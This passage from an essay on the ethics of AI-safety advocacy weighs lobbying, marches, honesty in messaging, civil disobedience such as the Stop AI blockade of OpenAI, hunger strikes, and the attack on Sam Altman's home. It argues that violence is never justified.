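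The author admits to having "skin in this game", since CeSIA does the kind of work the essay recommends. Several readers who agreed with the essay were advocates too. One of them warned that some messages put people off, and that lawmakers are unlikely to act if neither voters nor donors want them to. Another doubted that existing safety measures would be enough. A third argued that governments nearly always regulate after something has gone wrong, and that laws against hypothetical dangers usually miss the real ones.

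The essay answers that last objection with its best argument, that a disaster changes policy only if people in power already understand what it means and have a plan to hand. The response to Coxon's resignation fits this, as ControlAI had both contacts and a bill. But the claim that political will is *the* bottleneck is too broad. It fits hotlines and shared testing, which governments know how to set up, better than a long, verified slowdown, because inspectors still can't reliably find dangerous research that needs few chips. More meetings with ministers won't solve that problem directly, but they might persuade a minister to fund people who can.

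The same discussion proposes that everyone in the AI safety community telephone their representative, which would take little effort. If 2,500 Americans did so, each House office would get about six calls. That might have been plenty in New Hampshire, but an office that hears from tens of thousands of people a year could easily miss six calls unless they came in the week of a relevant vote or the callers followed up with a visit.

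### Where an hour would do most

The best-supported method for an ordinary citizen is to contact her own representative personally about a decision the representative can make soon. The Michigan and New Hampshire experiments support this directly for state legislators, and the staff surveys suggest that in Congress it works best face to face. Helping to organise a group that visits repeatedly probably ranks next, since one visit is easy to forget and the freeze and landmine campaigns both depended on such groups. A large peaceful protest can help, particularly if it builds a local movement before an election. Deep canvassing takes many hours to change minds a little, and form emails rank last.

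The order is less certain for professional advocates and donors. Researchers haven't tested years-long briefing campaigns like ControlAI's, and the null results for lobbyists came from single reports or meetings late in the process. A donor might therefore have more influence by funding people who help draft a bill than by paying for another fact sheet when the bill reaches the floor.

This ranking rests entirely on evidence about other subjects. No experiment has tested whether advocacy makes a government more likely to seek an agreement on frontier AI, and no frontier AI treaty has been completed for historians to explain. The estimate of one percentage point for 100,000 campaigners could be ten times too high or too low. That uncertainty matters most for a ban, which depends on two presidents and a rival government, and much less for a request that Congress double a $10 million testing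 budget. If the nurse and two colleagues visited their senator's office about the budget a month before the committee decided, they would at least be trying to influence a decision he can make, using a method that has worked elsewhere.

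## Which kinds of advocacy are required, optional or wrong?

Visiting the senator's office may be a good use of the nurse's afternoon without being a duty. Similarly, donating a kidney to a stranger does a great deal of good, but hardly anyone thinks healthy people are obliged to do it. Some methods are plainly wrong even when they work, such as bribing the senator for a vote on the testing budget.

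### From effective to required

A person has a duty to engage in a particular kind of advocacy only if it meets four conditions. It must have a reasonable chance of helping, compared with other things they could do in the same time. The burden on them must be small compared with what is at stake. The advocacy must suit their position, either because they can do it better than most people or because nobody else can do it in their place. And it must respect other people's rights.

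The bribe fails one of the four tests because it violates rights, so it is wrong however well it works. Donating a kidney fails another because the sacrifice is too great to require, so it is optional and admirable. Even an action that passes all four tests may not be compulsory. If the nurse could do about as much good by visiting the senator as by raising AI in her union, she should do one of them, but she may choose which. A minimum for everybody should therefore include only actions so easy that they hardly compete with other good work.

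| Action | Chance of helping | Cost | Whom it suits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting with AI in mind | Small, with large stakes | Some reading | Every voter | Minimum, if the candidates differ |
| Writing to or meeting a representative | Best in person, before a decision | An hour or an afternoon | Constituents | One informed message is the minimum |
| Giving money | Depends on the group | As much as the donor chooses | People with money to spare | Optional for most |
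| Joining a group | Good if it needs people | Several hours a month | People with time but no plan | Optional |
| Speaking publicly | Depends on the speaker | Reputation, sometimes a job | People who know something others don't | Optional for most |
| Marching | Uncertain | Half a day | Almost anyone | Optional |

The minimum duty includes voting, because nobody else can cast a person's vote. AI is only one issue to weigh, and a voter may reasonably choose a candidate who is worse on AI but much less likely to start a war. The minimum also includes writing to one's government in a year when it is about to decide an AI question one understands. The letter can support or oppose a treaty. A doctor who fears a long ban, for example, might oppose one. A man who already gives every free evening to foreign aid may skip the letter, as may a mother with two jobs, but both can still answer honestly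 when a candidate asks what worries them.

The other four actions are optional for most people, though the wealthy donor has to give to something, and a scientist with rare knowledge may have to speak. Joining a group helps most when it is short of people. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, was getting about 100 new volunteers a week until Jacob Coxon's warning, when 681 signed up in one week. After that, a new volunteer might have been more useful to a smaller organisation.

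Marching is the hardest kind of advocacy to judge. Yeni Şafak reports that in February 2026 more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) puts attendance at a second march, held by PauseAI's British branch on 21 November, at roughly 1,000. If each of those 1,000 people gave four hours, the same time would have allowed each of Britain's 650 MPs to receive two-hour visits from three constituents. The comparison is a little unfair, since marchers meet one another and some will go on to make those visits, but it shows why nobody can claim that a conscientious person had to march.

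Marchers also need to know what they are marching for. One man at the November march asked for "international regulation and collaboration". A fortnight later a different group, Pull The Plug, led a march for tighter regulation and a halt to new data centres. A bookkeeper there talked about lost jobs, farmland and water. Someone who mainly wants a treaty with China could sensibly go to the first march and skip the second. In July, about 400 people marched in San Francisco with a narrower request. *Stop AI Race* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the organisers wanted the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same. Executives can make that promise on their own, but governments would probably have to check it to make it credible.

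In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. Success depended partly on whether the harm was tangible and easy to trace, and whether the organisation had a workable alternative. British students, for example, forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had set their exam grades. They could point to the grades, and officials had another way to award them. A march for a treaty has neither advantage. Pi and colleagues deliberately chose prominent, well-documented cases, so their study can't be used to estimate how often protest works.

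### May advocates exaggerate, or keep quiet?

Honesty limits all of these actions except voting, because they involve telling people something. A campaigner who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may be tempted to tell a minister 50%, because ministers ignore small numbers. But the minister has to weigh this danger against others and can't do so with a false figure. If the exaggeration comes out, people will also be less likely to believe the next sound warning.

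Most exaggeration is less deliberate. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an AI safety advocate, says it is "simply a fact" that AI poses unacceptable risks to everyone. A reader correctly objected that whether a risk is acceptable is a judgement. Calling it a judgement would not have weakened the essay.

Omissions are harder to judge, because no letter can cover everything. The head of the French think tank CeSIA gives an example in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission that referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks but named none, not even cyberattacks. They invited CeSIA to sign. Its head spent two weeks pushing for a version that named the risks, then declined and sent a separate submission that named them.

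The other organisations had good reason to be tactful. They meant the text to gain them access to officials, and an official who stops reading at the word "extinction" learns nothing from the rest. Dean Ball reported after a summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles consider talk of very powerful AI impolite and regard "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an American imperialist idea. Many requests, such as an incident line, don't depend on the risk of extinction. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may start with his breathlessness and discuss cancer at the next appointment. CeSIA's head accepts that such restraint is sometimes right in a first meeting, and calls the other organisations' choice a defensible bet.

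The bet has two weaknesses. First, an official who adopts a measure without learning the reason for it can't defend it when it becomes inconvenient. Second, one group's silence misleads nobody, but if every group that fears a catastrophe doesn't mention it, officials will reasonably conclude that the experts aren't worried. CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, and its head now thinks that was a mistake.

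A fair rule is that advocates may choose what to say first, but may not leave people with a false idea of why they are asking or what they want next. By this rule, a group can argue for an incident line by talking about hackers, as long as it admits its other fears if asked. ControlAI waits to ask lawmakers for a ban until they know more about the subject, but it campaigns for the ban in public, so it deceives nobody. An organisation that assured a minister it wanted only testing, while secretly seeing testing as a step towards a ban, would be deceiving him. The joint submission is a borderline case, though CeSIA was probably right not to sign it. Its signatories told no lies, but the document was about unacceptable risks and its readers could not find out which ones the signatories had in mind.

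The nurse can begin with the wrong drug in a patient's notes because she cares about it, but she shouldn't present it as evidence that AI will kill everyone. An organisation that prefers not to state its fears can also invite somebody who will. AI Safety Connect, for example, holds events alongside international summits. At these events, officials have heard the researcher Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of doom at 99.999%, and some left shaken. Inviting him is honest if the hosts also mention that most experts' estimates are far lower.

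### Three views of lawbreaking

Civil disobedience is public, non-violent lawbreaking meant to change a law or policy. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, thought citizens of a nearly just democracy may engage in it under three conditions. The injustice must be serious and clear, such as denying a minority the vote. Except in extreme cases, people must already have tried legal means in good faith. And groups with equally strong grievances must limit their disobedience so that together they don't undermine respect for the law. Rawls also expected protesters to act openly and accept their punishment, which shows that they respect the law in general. They may break a law they don't object to, such as a trespass law, to protest another law or policy.

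Rawls mainly explained when people may disobey the law, but Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that they sometimes must. Philosophers usually say that people should obey the law out of justice, fairness, a duty to help those in danger, or membership of a political community. Delmas argues that under serious injustice the same reasons can require resistance, including unlawful resistance. For example, the duty to help those in danger requires a passer-by to climb the fence around a private pool if a child is drowning in it. Delmas also defends some acts that fall outside Rawls's account because they are secret or otherwise "uncivil".

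De Haan and Schwenkenbecher note that Avia Pasternak counts protest as part of a citizen's role in the state, even though lawbreaking may seem to fall outside that role.

The closest historical argument is the philosopher Bertrand Russell's. In 1960 he resigned as president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, whose leaders preferred lawful methods, and helped found the Committee of 100, which organised mass sit-downs. He argued that newspapers and governments kept the public ignorant of the danger, that a sit-down got into the papers when a reasoned speech did not, and that lawful persuasion was so slow that everyone would probably be dead before it worked. In September 1961 a London court jailed him, at 89, for a week.

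Russell's argument about publicity is weaker for AI. Coxon's post reached a huge audience without anyone breaking a law, and heads of government now discuss the subject openly. His argument about time applies better, since some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. But Russell's fear of imminent nuclear war, though reasonable, hasn't come true in 65 years, and governments agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Protesters can be wrong to think they have no time for lawful methods.

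### A locked door in San Francisco

Protests differ in whom they burden. A marcher gives up an afternoon, and passers-by put up with some noise. A hunger striker risks his own health. Someone who blocks a doorway obstructs other people to advance his cause, so he needs a better justification.

On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent international ban on developing AI, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that police told them they were on private property and could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they stayed. In June 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old retired teacher, of four misdemeanours. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail,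 hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI. Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed, on free speech grounds, the charge of interfering with a business.

Kaufmyn went to jail in August. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that the jury rejected her necessity defence. In California that defence requires, among other things, an emergency and no adequate legal alternative. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had testified for her. The article also quotes a supporter who compares her to Rosa Parks.

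She easily meets Rawls's demand for openness. She acted in public, said she was prepared to go to jail, and served a week there, as Bertrand Russell did. Whether the injustice was clear is debatable. Experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, but nobody disputes that the companies never asked the public whether it accepted the risk.

The biggest difficulty is that Stop AI locked the door before campaigners had made much use of legal means. They had barely begun to approach lawmakers, and the Sanders–Casar bill was still 19 months away. Kaufmyn has since said that her group is turning from the companies to City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She could have started there, or better still with her representative in Congress, since a city government can't negotiate with China. She might reply that this was one of Rawls's extreme cases, but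 blocking a door for a short time couldn't have made anyone safer, which weakens that reply.

The chain also made the protest worse, because people inside might have needed that door in a fire. The risk was small, but the protesters imposed it on office workers without asking them, which is what they accuse AI companies of doing. They would have made the same point by sitting on the pavement.

So the blockade was not a duty, and by Rawls's conditions it wasn't justified either, though it was much less serious than an attack on anyone. A short, open sit-in that left the exits clear could be justified if, for example, the American government hid a test showing that a model had escaped its makers' control and refused to let Congress discuss it. Joining would still be optional for almost everybody, because people can lose a job or a visa over a criminal record.

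Delmas's argument applies better to an insider than to a blockader. An engineer who broke a confidentiality agreement to tell Congress about the hidden test would be helping the people in danger, and perhaps nobody else could do it.

Pull The Plug, the group behind the December march, uses milder disruption. According to Formosa Deportiva, four of the group's members interrupted a technology industry dinner at a hotel by unfurling a banner and shouting until people wrestled them out. The guests lost only a few minutes of a speech, but the activists didn't offer them an argument or ask the government for anything, so it is hard to see how the protest brings an agreement closer.

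### Going hungry outside Anthropic

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. In a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, he said that people were "in an emergency" and asked them to take experts' warnings seriously. Elliot Callender began another hunger strike there in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reports that he wants the company to stop using AI to improve AI and spend all its money on lobbying for a treaty between two countries. He has also urged Californians to call their governor.

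A hunger strike on a public pavement breaks no law and blocks nobody's way, so Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience don't apply to it. An adult may risk his own health for a cause, but a hunger strike also puts pressure on others. Callender said it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to continue for more than 40 days. That comes close to telling the company's staff that they will be responsible if he dies, when he could end the danger himself by eating. Gandhi, who fasted often, thought people should fast only against those who love them, and only to reform those people, not to extort something from them. Anthropic says it shares many of the strikers' fears, so the appeal to conscience isn't absurd, but no company could hand over its whole budget because one man refused food.

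We know little about whether hunger strikes work. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post about Reichstadter had reviewed the research on large non-violent protests and was about 90% confident that they help, but was very uncertain about hunger strikes because they are so different. Another commenter argued against making such behaviour visible at all, which is a reasonable worry because a frightened teenager might copy it. Hunger strikes fail the cost test so badly that they can never be a duty, and campaign groups shouldn't recruit for them. A striker's friends should help him see a doctor and stop without embarrassment.

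Reichstadter had already risked his own health. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that police later arrested him for allegedly returning to OpenAI's premises against a judge's order.

### Why a high risk doesn't justify violence

Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between the AI safety movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures. Some people treat that gap as a sign of insincerity, arguing that campaigners would be bombing the companies if they really thought AI might kill everyone.

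In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. Nobody was hurt. Days earlier, someone had fired 13 bullets through the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) reports that some people online called Altman's attacker a hero.

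Such attacks violate rights that don't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. Most philosophers allow force in defence of others only when it is necessary, proportionate and likely to stop the threat. Burning an executive's house meets none of these conditions, because lawful means are available, the fire could easily kill family members or neighbours who have no part in building AI, and the company would carry on. Threats are wrong too, even if nobody carries them out, because a councilman who votes out of fear is no longer representing his constituents.

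In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that attacking AI companies or researchers would not stop the threat. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the most pessimistic position in the debate and expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments ban it everywhere. If one company disappeared, its rivals would buy its share of the chips. If one researcher died, somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims. Even if a few months' delay were worth having, as a less pessimistic reader might think, governments would probably spend it protecting AI companies and hunting for terrorists. A higher estimate of the risk doesn't strengthen the case for violence either. If violence makes an agreement less likely, it does ten times as much damage when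 the danger is 50% as when it is 5%.

People are also often wrong. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons, a policy few peace campaigners would defend now. With violence, one person's mistake is enough to cause harm. If 1,000 frightened people each have an independent 0.1% chance of mistakenly concluding that an attack would help, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. A group that must persuade a parliament before anything happens is much less exposed to it.

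Democratic legitimacy also counts against attacks. The campaigners' best complaint is that a few executives are making a decision for everybody without asking. An attacker also decides for everybody without asking, and has less excuse, since the executives are at least subject to laws that voters can change.

Critics answer that a treaty rests on force too, and Yudkowsky agrees. Under the ban he proposes, states would be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an air strike if diplomacy failed. He replies that lawful force comes from a few known sources and that people can avoid it by following rules they can learn, whereas nobody can avoid a stranger with a petrol bomb. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't make every lawful use of force right. An air strike could kill technicians, and a strike on a data centre in North Korea might provoke a nuclear state, though Yudkowsky thinks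 retaliation unlikely. Anyone who asks a senator to support such a ban should explain how states might have to enforce it, as Yudkowsky does, because the senator may prefer a weaker agreement.

Violence would also damage the cause. *You can't trust violence* warns that attacks would help critics discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and turn AI into a security matter, making public oversight and international cooperation much harder. This last effect would be especially bad for anyone who wants the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of major non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Those campaigns sought to overthrow governments or win independence, so the figures are only a rough guide to a campaign for a treaty.

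### What the campaign groups say

The main groups condemned the attack on Altman at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) says violence and intimidation "of any kind" have no place in the debate. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) also rejects harassment. It says the suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none explicitly calling for violence, but never held a role or attended an event. PauseAI's American branch requires volunteers to sign an agreement to be non-violent and obey the law, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

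Stop AI accepts blockades but rejects violence, including attacks on property. This rule faced a serious test in late 2025. According to JBizNews' *Pause AI and Stop AI*, co-founder Sam Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Members warned the AI companies' security teams and publicly told Kirchner that they cared about him. When the suspect in the Altman case asked on Stop AI's server whether talking about violence would get him banned, moderators said yes and he never came back.

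Some critics think condemning violence isn't enough. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads* quotes Dean Ball, who calls the pause movement's rhetoric "out of control", and the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who thinks talk of extinction radicalises vulnerable people. Campaigners who believe in the danger can't honestly stop mentioning it, and the chance that someone might misuse a warning doesn't make it false. But they can choose their targets and tone. At the San Francisco march in July, three months after the attack on Altman's home, the organiser led the crowd in chanting obscenities about him, which was lawful but a poor way to ask for a promise.

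PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful campaigns make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, thezvi expects it to become harder to describe the danger accurately without encouraging someone to attack. Lawmakers can make this easier by responding to people who use lawful methods. If the nurse gets a real answer to her questions about the incident line, she can show it to a colleague who has begun to say letters are useless.
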